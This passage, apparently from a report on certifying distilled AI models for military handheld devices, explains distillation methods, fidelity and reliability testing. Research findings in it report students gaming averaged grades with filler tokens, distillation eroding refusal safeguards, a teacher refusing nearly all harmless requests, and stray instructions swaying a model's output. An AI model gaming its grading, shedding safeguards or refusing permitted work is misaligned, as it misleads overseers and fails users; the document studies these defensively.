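Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned too low a default score for that class. After they raised the default, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the size of the correction using the test set, which somewhat inflates the figure, but the student had clearly learned a lot about threes from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for other digits.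 Inspecting the training images therefore won't show a certifier everything a student has learned to recognise.

Some methods train the student on more than the teacher's outputs. In feature-based distillation, the student's inner layers learn to reproduce the teacher's, although choosing which layers to pair is still an open problem. Relation-based distillation trains the student to keep inputs as far apart in its internal representation as they are in the teacher's. Girija and colleagues also describe distilling into a student whose weights already have the low precision of the final device, so that training can compensate for the rounding.

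### Hard labels for text

When the teacher generates text, as it did for the PLA code summariser and the Arabic legal models, the usual method is ordinary fine-tuning of the student on that text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student assigned to it, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

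Training on hard labels requires very little access to the teacher, but it suffers from exposure bias. The student learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own, including any mistakes, which it has not been trained to recover from. These errors can accumulate as the output gets longer, so the problem is probably minor for a student that outputs five codes and larger for one that reasons at length before it answers.

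### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids exposure bias by having the student write the text while the teacher's probabilities grade each token. Developers of several large models, including Qwen3 and GLM-5, have adopted it. The usual aim is to minimise the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *q*(*y* | *x*) · log [ *q*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*) ]

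*x* is the prompt, and *y* is one possible answer. *q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student writes *y* in response to *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the teacher does. The sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

There are too many possible texts to sum over, so the student generates a sample of answers and software averages the logarithm over them. Because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits into one term per token. Each token's grade is log *p* − log *q*. A positive grade means the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and training then raises the student's probability for that token.

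Suppose the answer is a single token naming the ship. The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.87 to "cargo ship", 0.12 to "warship" and 0.02 to "fishing boat", and the student assigns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The grades, calculated from the unrounded probabilities, are +0.26, −0.74 and −1.74 respectively. Their average, weighted by how often the student writes each answer, is −0.16, so the divergence is 0.16.

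The ordinary, or forward, divergence swaps *p* and *q*, and minimising it amounts to soft-label training. It penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write. The reverse form mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher rarely would, so a small student can concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers. Usage varies, and *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) calls the formula above "forward", so a training record should contain the formula itself.

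Students trained on their own text can do well on a narrow task. Girija and colleagues cite a translation student with 77 million weights that outperformed PaLM, a general model with 540 billion, when PaLM was given only a few examples.

### What access each method needs

Closed models usually return only text, which rules out several of these methods. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), GKD, an early on-policy method, needs the teacher's scores for every token in a vocabulary that the two models share, including tokens the student didn't write.

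| Method | Who writes the training text | What the developers need from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Teacher | Text |
| Soft labels for a classifier | Nobody | Probabilities for every class, once per input |
| On-policy distillation | Student, throughout training | Probabilities for the student's tokens, throughout training |
| Stored student text | Student, once before training | Probabilities for the student's tokens, once |
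| Text-only on-policy methods | Student | Text to compare with the student's |

The text-only methods are recent. One trains an additional model, a discriminator, to bring the student's text closer to the teacher's. *SODA* (2026) proposes a version that needs less compute and contrasts the teacher's answers with a single stored set of the student's. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student keeps writing new answers and gets feedback based on several teacher answers to the same prompt. All of these methods have to infer what the teacher's probabilities would show.

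A closed teacher also creates a risk of sabotage. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes how a provider can rewrite a teacher's text so that students trained on it become much less accurate, while the teacher's answers stay almost as good. This defence is meant for people who distil without permission, but a force with permission can't easily tell from the text alone whether it received the original version. That is another reason to have medics supply the held-out answers. With a downloaded teacher, the force gets the probabilities and can repeat the process later.

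### When a stronger teacher does worse

A more capable teacher does not always produce a better student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several teachers with a student of 1.7 billion weights that had only been pretrained. Two of the teachers had received extra reinforcement learning. The larger, with 4 billion weights, averaged 65.4% on seven mathematics tests, and the smaller, with 1.7 billion, averaged 50.2%. The student reached 26.7% with the larger teacher and 28.1% with the smaller one.

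The gap is smaller than the paper describes. Wang and colleagues write that the stronger teacher's student stayed near 2% on one of the tests, AIME 2025, but their results table puts it between 9 and 14%, depending on the variant. They attribute the failure to the teacher's grades. A useful teacher grades the tokens in the student's correct answers higher than those in its wrong ones, but the strongest teacher did the reverse. When they switched to a student that had already been trained further after pretraining, the stronger teacher did better, though only by about one point on average over four tests. The evidence supports testing more than one teacher but doesn't show that strong teachers are generally bad.

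They also found that students can exploit the way the grades are averaged. If a wrong answer has 100 tokens with an average grade of −0.5, adding 900 filler tokens graded zero raises the average to −0.05, although the answer is just as wrong. Other students wrote a confident opening sentence and stopped. Limiting the size of the grades reduced both problems. Neither can occur if the function has a fixed number of output codes and the student doesn't write out its reasoning first.

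Even a suitable teacher helps more on some answers than on others. Armandpour and colleagues estimated which change at each token would most improve a student's chance of a correct answer, then compared it with the change that distillation would make, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). For a student with 1.7 billion weights on a true-or-false reading test, the average score was 0.058 when the student's answer was wrong and 0.001 when it was right. The teacher was therefore more useful when the student was wrong, but even then most of its influence had little to do with correctness. Some of it affected only style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". No single teacher or set-up was best across tasks.

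In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) use known correct answers to filter the student's answers for training. They keep a correct answer only if the teacher's average grade for it isn't negative, and a wrong one only if the grade isn't positive. Across seven mathematics tests, this raised one student's average score from 40.7% to 45.9% and another's from 44.3% to 49.4%. For evacuation codes, the same filter would require a medic's answer to every training message, and developers often choose distillation because they have too few such answers.

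### When stored text is better than fresh text

On-policy distillation takes a lot of computation because the student has to keep writing new text during training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simpler method in which the student writes all its answers once, before training, and the teacher grades them once. The comparison covered 17 pairs of teachers and students with 1.5 to 235 billion weights. The simpler method gave better results in 14 pairs, by up to about 13 percentage points, and was at most 2.6 points behind in the other three. Its training was up to 11 times as fast.

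The result depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured this by counting how many of each model's 64 most likely tokens the two shared at each position in the student's text. Fresh text helped only when this overlap was high. When it was low, the student's answers tended to grow longer during training and drift into text that the teacher would almost never write, where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. Replacing the stored student text with teacher text made the results worse in both pairs of models they tried, so having the student write the text still helps. The method also failed with a student that had only been pretrained, because its first answers were too weak to learn from.

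Most of this research uses mathematics problems, which have long answers that a program can check, so the findings may not carry over to short codes or ship images. Stored text also helps with certification because it leaves a fixed data set that an examiner can inspect, whereas on-policy text is lost unless the developers log it.

### The Army-supported comparison

*Constrained Edge AI Deployment* (Sander, Moe and colleagues, 2025) directly compares distillation with ordinary fine-tuning. The US Army Research Laboratory supported the work, and one of its employees took part. The researchers started from OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open language model with seven billion weights. They repeatedly pruned neurons and retrained the remaining network on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five answer choices. They fine-tuned one version on the correct answers and distilled the other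 from the original model's probabilities, which they had computed once and stored. Distillation needed no correct answers.

The table shows the results with all 9,741 training questions. Accuracy is measured on 1,140 test questions. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the answers, so a low value means the model is confident.

| Weights kept | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, distilled | Entropy, fine-tuned | Entropy, distilled |
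|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (original) | 74.7% | 74.7% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 91% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 81% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 57.9% | 59.8% | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 61% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 36.5% | 39.0% | 1.01 | 0.87 |

With light pruning there was no real difference. Distillation did better from 70% downwards, as it did in every run with a quarter, half or three quarters of the training questions. At 50%, its lead ranged from 2.5 to 5.5 points. With 1,140 questions, chance could explain a difference of two or three points in a single comparison, but distillation led in all twelve. *Constrained Edge AI Deployment*, published in the proceedings of the military communications conference MILCOM 2025, claims "comparable or superior" accuracy in its abstract, and the results support that.

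The entropy results may matter more in the field. At 81%, both versions were right equally often, but the fine-tuned one was much more confident. It also answered 99% of its training questions correctly, which suggests it had memorised them. If a device passes uncertain cases to a person, an overconfident model will pass on too few. But Sander and colleagues didn't directly measure how well confidence matched accuracy, and at 50% the fine-tuned version was less confident than the other.

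The student in this experiment was a pruned copy of its teacher and started with the teacher's weights, so the result concerns repairing a pruned model and doesn't establish that a separate small model learns better from a teacher than from human labels. At half size, both versions were too inaccurate to be useful, and Sander and colleagues acknowledge that better pruning methods lose only 2 to 4% at a similar size.

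### Choices a certifier will ask about

A certifier will want to know which teacher and version the developers used, what instructions they gave it, and why they chose that teacher. The teacher's test score is weak evidence for that choice, given Wang and colleagues' result with the stronger teacher. Held-out results from students trained on the outputs of two or three different teachers would be better evidence.

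The base model may matter just as much. Wang and colleagues let their models try each problem up to 1,024 times and found that the untrained student eventually caught up with the distilled ones. On-policy distillation had mainly taught the student to reach solutions it could already find in fewer attempts. Armandpour and colleagues point to a mathematical reason: the training update for each token is proportional to the probability that the student already gives it. A base model that almost never produces the right code for a type of message is therefore a poor starting point for this method. The choice of base model and its relation to the teacher also affect which traits the student can inherit.

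Developers can train an image classifier from random weights if they have enough images. A student that has to understand soldiers' messages will almost certainly have to start from a pretrained language model, and it will keep some of that model's other abilities. The certifier needs to know which starting point the developers used, and can't tell from the student's file size or output format.

The student can write free text or have a fixed output layer with one score for each permitted answer. With a "not stated" option for each line, the evacuation student would need 6 scores for line 3, 5 each for lines 4 and 6, and 6 each for lines 7 and 8. These 28 scores would replace a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A student with a fixed output layer never continues its own text, so it has no exposure bias and doesn't need on-policy training. The developers can train it on the teacher's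 codes alone, so they can use a closed teacher.

The ship recogniser can use a fixed layer too. Hinton and colleagues built specialist image classifiers from a general one with 15,000 classes, and merged the classes each specialist didn't need into a single "dustbin" class. Similarly, the ship recogniser's developers could add up a general teacher's probabilities for everything outside the function and use the total as the soft label for *other*. But a fixed layer is less flexible. If a new edition of the evacuation form adds a sixth code to line 8, as the Ranger handbook does, the developers have to add an output and retrain the student.

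## What the student keeps and loses of its teacher

By the time developers have trained a student, they usually know a good deal about its teacher. The provider has published safety tests, outside researchers have run public benchmarks, and in the evacuation example medics have compared the teacher's codes with their own. That evidence could apply to the student only if the student behaves like its teacher within the function. Outside the function, a force wants the student to be able to do far less than its teacher. Experiments give reason to doubt that students reliably match their teachers within the function or lose the teachers' other abilities, and how much a student can do outside the function depends heavily on the weights it starts from.

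### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal behaviour

Developers measure a classifier's fidelity by running the student and teacher on the same inputs and counting how often their top class matches, whether or not the class is correct. A student can be as accurate as its teacher and still disagree with it. Suppose each codes 950 of 1,000 evacuation messages correctly. They agree on all 1,000 if they make the same mistakes on the same 50 messages, but disagree on 100, or 10%, if they fail on different messages.

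High agreement doesn't prove that the student copied its teacher. Two unrelated models that are each 95% accurate will both be right on about 90% of inputs (0.95 × 0.95), so they agree at least that often. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by training a control student in the same way on a different teacher. If the control student agrees with the original teacher as often as the real student does, the agreement comes from general accuracy rather than copying.

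In one study, a student copied its teacher almost perfectly on an easy task. The teacher, a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, was about 85% accurate, and the student agreed with it on over 99% of test images, so the student had copied almost all its mistakes too. On photographs in 100 classes, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on less than 80% of test images, even with extra synthetic training images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training method reached 86% agreement, and control students often came close to the real ones.

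The teacher and student were the same size, so size can't explain the mismatch. Stanton and colleagues traced much of it to training, which failed to find weights that matched the teacher even on the training images. In one set-up, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. It came close to 100% only when the student started from a mixture of random weights and at least 37.5% of the teacher's finished weights. Most developers can't start a student this way because it differs from the teacher in size or design.

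Later work supports the general finding. On small image data sets, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that fidelity was always below 100%, although students that matched their teachers more closely tended to gain more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested small students of a language model with 14 billion weights and measured agreement of 89.1% and 94.5% on two sets of arithmetic word problems. Any accurate model would produce some of those matches. Students that agreed more closely with the teacher did not tend to be more accurate, and on one of the sets they tended to be less accurate. Evacuation codes are probably more like these short, rule-bound answers than like photographs in 100 classes, while ship images may be closer to the photographs.

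Evidence about the teacher is still useful because it helps bound the student's error rate. If the teacher is wrong on 3% of messages and the student disagrees with it on 4%, the student is wrong on at least 1% and at most 7%. Developers can count disagreements without human labels, so they can use every message they collect. However, the teacher's error rate and the disagreement rate must be measured on the same kind of message. At 86% agreement, the upper bound is the teacher's error rate plus 14 percentage points, which is too loose to be much use.

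### The cases that change

A small average difference can hide a large one on a few inputs. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) showed this for pruning and quantization in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. The losses were larger than the gains and concentrated in fewer classes. Storing the weights at 8 bits did less damage, affecting 119 classes.

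Hooker and colleagues then identified the images that pruned networks usually labelled differently from unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up one in ten test images. They were already hard for an unpruned network, which got only 40% of them right. When 85 people examined a sample, they found that 44% required a choice between closely similar classes, compared with 9% of other images. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20%, so some of the apparent forgetting was disagreement with bad labels. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and fog, which is a problem for a ship recogniser that must distinguish similar hulls in haze.

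Distillation also affects some classes and groups more than others. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi, 2024) found that it significantly changed accuracy on as many as 41% of image classes, compared with either the teacher or a small network trained without one. Some of these changes may be improvements, and higher distillation temperatures made the students' results more even across groups of people. In an experiment on census data in *Teacher's pet* (2021), distillation improved overall accuracy but reduced it for certain subgroups. In the evacuation example, a student could match its teacher on 95% of messages and still miss most requests for a ventilator if those are rare in the training set.

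### Confidence and explanations

Students with high fidelity may also be well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. When Stanton and colleagues trained image students on groups of networks, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. High fidelity can therefore be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

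Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, studied where student language models are uncertain after on-policy distillation. They measured how widely the student and teacher each spread their probability at every token of the student's text, and correlated the two series. In successful runs, the correlation rose along with the student's mathematics scores. They also gave one teacher another teacher's pattern of uncertainty without changing which tokens it preferred, and that pattern alone improved the student. Whether the teacher had solved the training problems made surprisingly little difference. One student's average score rose from 13.0% to 26.7% when it trained only on problems its teacher had got wrong, and to 26.4% when it trained on problems the teacher had solved.

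The correlation between the student's and teacher's uncertainty doesn't show that the student is calibrated. Correlation doesn't measure the overall level of uncertainty, so a student whose uncertainty was a tenth of its teacher's at every token would have a correlation of 1 while being far more confident. To check the evacuation student's calibration, developers have to compare its stated probabilities with the medics' answers.

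Explanations are harder to check. An explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the answer, but readers can find an unfaithful one convincing. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025), 117 people rated explanations written by small students. Their ratings are evidence of how well the explanations read, but not of whether they are faithful. The best-rated student had learned from explanations that the teacher had criticised and revised, and had also been trained to give wrong answers when shown wrong explanations. But the teacher had written its explanations after being given the correct answer. One of the training methods also taught answering and explaining as separate tasks, each with its own label in the prompt, so nothing forced the explanation to match the reason for the answer.

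An examiner also cannot assume that the student reasons as its teacher does. Ramesh and colleagues measured how similar the wording of the two models' reasoning was, and found that this similarity was only weakly linked to the student's accuracy. Good students often reached their answers by different steps from the teacher's. In some students, the written reasoning does affect the result. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined students of DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Whether a student refused a harmful request varied much less when the researchers held the reasoning text fixed. In one student, the first sentence of the reasoning was enough to determine whether it refused some requests.

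### Safeguards that weaken

Providers train general models to refuse harmful requests. A student can lose this behaviour if its training set contains no refusals from the teacher to copy, or if the training weakens refusals that its starting model already had. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested a student with 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. The table shows how often each model responded safely to harmful requests, as judged by another language model.

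| Test | Starting model (Llama 3.3) | Student | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Deceptive phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student did worse than its starting model on all four tests. Compared with its teacher, R1, it did worse on two, better on one and the same on one. R1's safeguards were weak, so the student had little to inherit. The results are stronger evidence that distillation damages the safeguards a student starts with than that it fails to pass on the teacher's.

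Other measurements of lost safeguards vary widely, so a force can't rely on a figure from someone else's student. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with matching models that had not had the reasoning training. The share of adversarial requests handled safely fell from 80% to 20%. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports much smaller losses for six students of R1, with two measures of refusal falling by 1.3% and 4.9%. Further safety training then raised one of those measures from 51% to 66%, above its level before distillation.

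Harmless training data can cause the damage too. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three pairs of models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, changing only a small set of added weights. The Llama student's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 12% to 40% on one of four tests, and the Gemma student's rose from 16% to 51% on another. On a third test, AdvBench, no student exceeded 6%.

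The format of the training text made a large difference. Chat models expect special markers around each message, and when the training text lacked them, the Gemma student's rate rose only to 19%. Rates rose most when both teacher and student used the markers, and by only one to two points when the student alone used them. These results fit poorly with Budathoki and colleagues' explanation that the damage comes mainly from the format on the student's side. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers damaged the Gemma and Qwen students about as much as distillation did, so any further training seems to cause much of the loss.

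Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), students trained on R1's safe answers still gave harmful ones. The reasoning before those answers showed risky patterns, such as failing to notice that a request was harmful, or noticing and elaborating anyway. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) also reports that students became less safe after training on a teacher's responses. One suggested but untested cause is that students magnify small flaws in the teacher, since 3.1% of the attacks succeeded against the teacher itself.

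Some students acquire safeguards. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining. The student at first complied with a request for tools to collect email addresses from websites. After 250 training steps it apologised but still named tools, and after 1,000 it refused. Students can also improve on a teacher that refuses too much. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not learn to do the same.

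The evacuation student doesn't need most of these refusals, but it does need to keep its teacher's ability to answer "not stated" when a message leaves something out. If nearly all the training messages are complete, the student may stop giving that answer, much as the others stopped refusing. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too often. Kini and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning refused 83% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5% before. Developers therefore need test messages with missing details as well as complete ones.

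### Abilities left over from the starting model

Unlike a student that starts from random weights, one built on a pretrained language model keeps some of that model's other abilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on only the English text. The English-only model was then the teacher for two students. One started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other started from random weights, and both learned to match the teacher's probabilities almost exactly. In their outputs, neither student showed more ability in Korean than the teacher.

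The researchers then trained all three models on Korean text for 500 steps. The student that had started as the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two. The random-start student learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had no earlier training in Korean. A test of outputs alone would have missed this difference. A second experiment, with addition and subtraction as the permitted skills and multiplication and division as the unwanted ones, gave the same pattern.

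In practice, nobody has a perfect teacher that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues started with a model that had both the wanted and unwanted skills, then trained it further to suppress the unwanted one, a process called unlearning. One method trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens when it sees the unwanted material. Unlearning alone is easy to reverse with a little retraining. When they distilled the suppressed model into a student with random starting weights, retraining restored the ability much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as in a model that had never seen the material. The result was weaker when unlearning had also damaged the wanted skills, as happened with one method in arithmetic.

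Training from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

*θ*<sub>student</sub> = (1 − *α*) · *θ*<sub>suppressed</sub> + *α* · *β* · *N*

Here *θ* is a model's weights, *N* is random noise, *α* sets how much of the old model to discard, and *β* sets the strength of the noise. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, the student starts with 40% of each old weight plus 6% of a random one. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to recover but took longer to repair. The strongest setting matched a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, used 60 to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

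The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights, to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The knowledge became harder to recover, but the student scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

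These experiments removed one ability and kept everything else, whereas a bounded function needs a student that keeps one ability and little else. A student trained from random weights on evacuation messages alone would be narrower, but it might never learn enough English to understand an unusual message. Narrow training can also fail altogether, as Michaud and colleagues found with bit-string puzzles. Even a student that starts from random weights won't be narrower if its teacher's probabilities pass on the unwanted skill, as they did when Hinton and colleagues' digit student learned to recognize threes.

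### What a fixed output layer removes

The evacuation student outputs 28 scores instead of text, so it can't write instructions for a bomb, insult its user or invent a code. Losing the ability to refuse harmful requests therefore matters much less for it than for a student that writes text. A language model whose software blocks invalid tokens gives the same outputs in normal use, but the model can still write text if someone changes the software.

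The fixed output layer doesn't stop the student from choosing the wrong permitted code, such as "routine" for an urgent patient. A student that began as a language model may also retain some ability to follow instructions, so a sentence such as "treat this as urgent whatever else it says" could change its choice. Someone who captures the device could attach a new output layer and retrain the model. If the starting model was public, an enemy would gain little general ability this way, since they could have downloaded that model. But the developers still couldn't claim that the student's leftover abilities are gone.

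### Measuring agreement and leftover abilities

Developers should divide the test messages into subgroups before they look at the results. For evacuation requests, there could be a subgroup for each code on each line, and others for messages with missing details, heavy misspelling, or combinations that medics consider dangerous. Medics code every message, and the developers run the teacher, the final student and a control student on the same messages. The developers then count each possible outcome separately within each subgroup, because different outcomes call for different responses.

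| Teacher | Student | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No problem found | Check that the student's confidence is justified |
| Right | Wrong | Distillation lost something | Add training messages of this type |
| Wrong | Same wrong code | The student may have copied an error | Replace the teacher's labels with medics' codes |
| Wrong | Different wrong code | The messages may be hard or ambiguous | Review the description of the function |
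| Wrong | Right | The student departed from its teacher for the better | Keep it, but don't credit the teacher |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages call for special equipment, and that the student agrees with its teacher on 70% of those and 98% of the other 900. Overall agreement is then 95.2%, which looks good even though the student disagrees with its teacher on 30 of the 100 messages where a mistake can leave a crew without a hoist.

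The off-task set measures how narrow the student is. It should contain requests to translate, write code, do arithmetic and answer general questions, along with harmful requests and ordinary evacuation messages that contain a stray instruction. Developers run it on the starting model and the student, first with the output restrictions and then without them. If the student has a fixed output layer, they can put the starting model's original layer back for the unrestricted run. The prompts won't reveal every trait the student has acquired from unrelated data, so finding the rest takes a separate search.

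Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment shows that a student can fail all these prompts and still have the abilities. The developers should therefore briefly retrain copies of the student on each off-task skill, and do the same with a model of the same design that was trained from random weights on the function alone. If the student learns a skill much faster than that model, the record submitted for approval should list the skill as suppressed rather than absent.

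## How much testing a student needs

Comparing a student with its teacher shows where distillation went wrong, but an approval authority also needs to know how often the student will make mistakes in use. The number of test inputs required depends on the error rate the authority will accept and how confident it wants to be. Model size doesn't affect this number, so a student needs as many tests as a teacher that does the same job.

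### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the student fails on a fraction *p* of all evacuation messages, and testers pick messages at random from the kind that soldiers send. The student gets one message right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* messages in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A student that fails once in 1,000 messages would get through 100 of them without an error about 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence. It would get through 2,995 only 5% of the time. Testers who see a clean run that long can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the general rule:

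*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is close to 3/*p*. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the same approach to models that give yes-or-no answers and describes it as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, where a single test can be very expensive.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
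|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,440 |

Testers should decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If they plan for 2,995 tests with no failures, see one failure and then extend the run to 4,740, the chance of passing a student that fails once in 1,000 messages rises from 5% to 7.6%. Strict tests also reject many good students. A student that fails once in 2,000 messages, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests.

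If the developers retrain the student to correct a failure, the count of failure-free tests starts again. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this point about ordinary programs, where a repair can introduce a new fault and only a long run without failures can show that it didn't. The problem is worse for a neural network because retraining can change its answer to any message. The new run also needs new messages, since the developers have now seen the old ones.

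The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Three thousand video frames from one flight show the same few ships in the same light, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Three thousand messages from ten soldiers have the same problem, though less severely.

### Very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long this approach would take for aircraft controls. They used a typical requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

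The outlook is better for systems that people use rarely and can test quickly. Butler and Finelli give the expected time until the first failure in testing as roughly

*D* = *R* · *K* · *t* / *P*

where *R* is the time one test takes, *K* is how many inputs the system receives per unit of time in use, *t* is the length of the mission and *P* is the permitted chance of failure during it. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years apply to a system that receives ten inputs per second. For a system that receives one input a month, the same requirement takes 16 days. They warn that this is optimistic, because someone also has to judge whether each answer is right.

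The evacuation student is a slow system of this kind. A ship recogniser that processes ten images per second is fast, and at one error in 10,000 images it would make 3.6 errors an hour. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a failure rate per request for systems that act only when called on, and a rate over time for systems that run continuously. "99.99% accurate" could therefore be a reasonable requirement for the evacuation student and a poor one for the ship recogniser.

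Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean run says about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing, after running for *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only 50%. An observer can claim a higher chance only with good reasons other than the test results to expect the system to work. Developers might point out that their earlier students, made with the same process, all passed. If all five earlier students passed, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a 6/7 chance of passing, or about 86%. This also assumes that the new student is comparable to the old ones, which is hard to show if its teacher or base model has changed.

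These limits still shape safety standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although it states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. For the evacuation student, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 is feasible, but showing one below 1 in 10,000 is expensive. A rate below 1 in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, more than any force is likely to label.

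### What a smaller model saves

The number of tests, *n*, depends on the failure rate and the level of confidence, not on the number of weights. A teacher restricted to the same codes and given the same messages therefore needs the same 2,995 tests as the student. Testing is feasible for both because someone has described the function narrowly enough for testers to draw a fair sample of inputs. Shrinking a model doesn't make such a sample possible. EdgeRunner 20B runs on a laptop, but it accepts any request, so nobody can say what a random sample of its inputs should contain. If a unit starts using the evacuation student for supply requests, the student needs a second set of tests, even though its weights are the same.

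A student's small size alone justifies little extra trust before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini count simplicity among the reasons why engineers trust a design, but in ordinary engineering simplicity helps because people can follow how the design works. They can't do this with a network of even a few million weights. Size does matter, however, for proofs that cover all inputs in a set.

A student runs tests faster than its teacher. At a tenth of a second per message, a student would finish 29,956 messages in 50 minutes, while a large teacher that took ten seconds per message would need 83 hours. But medics have to supply the correct codes for either model, which takes about 500 hours at one minute per message. The student saves only computer time, which usually costs less than the medics' time.

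Testers can also run the student's final, frozen file on the actual handheld device, with its own microphone and chip, and on many devices at once. A student with a fixed output layer, set to choose the highest-scoring code, should give the same answer each time it receives the same message on the same device. A general model may pick its tokens partly at random, so it can answer a message correctly once and wrongly the next time. Its answers also depend on its written instructions and any earlier conversation, which gives testers more conditions to fix or sample. A force that downloads a teacher, freezes it and turns off the randomness gets most of these advantages too, but can't test it on a device too small to run it.

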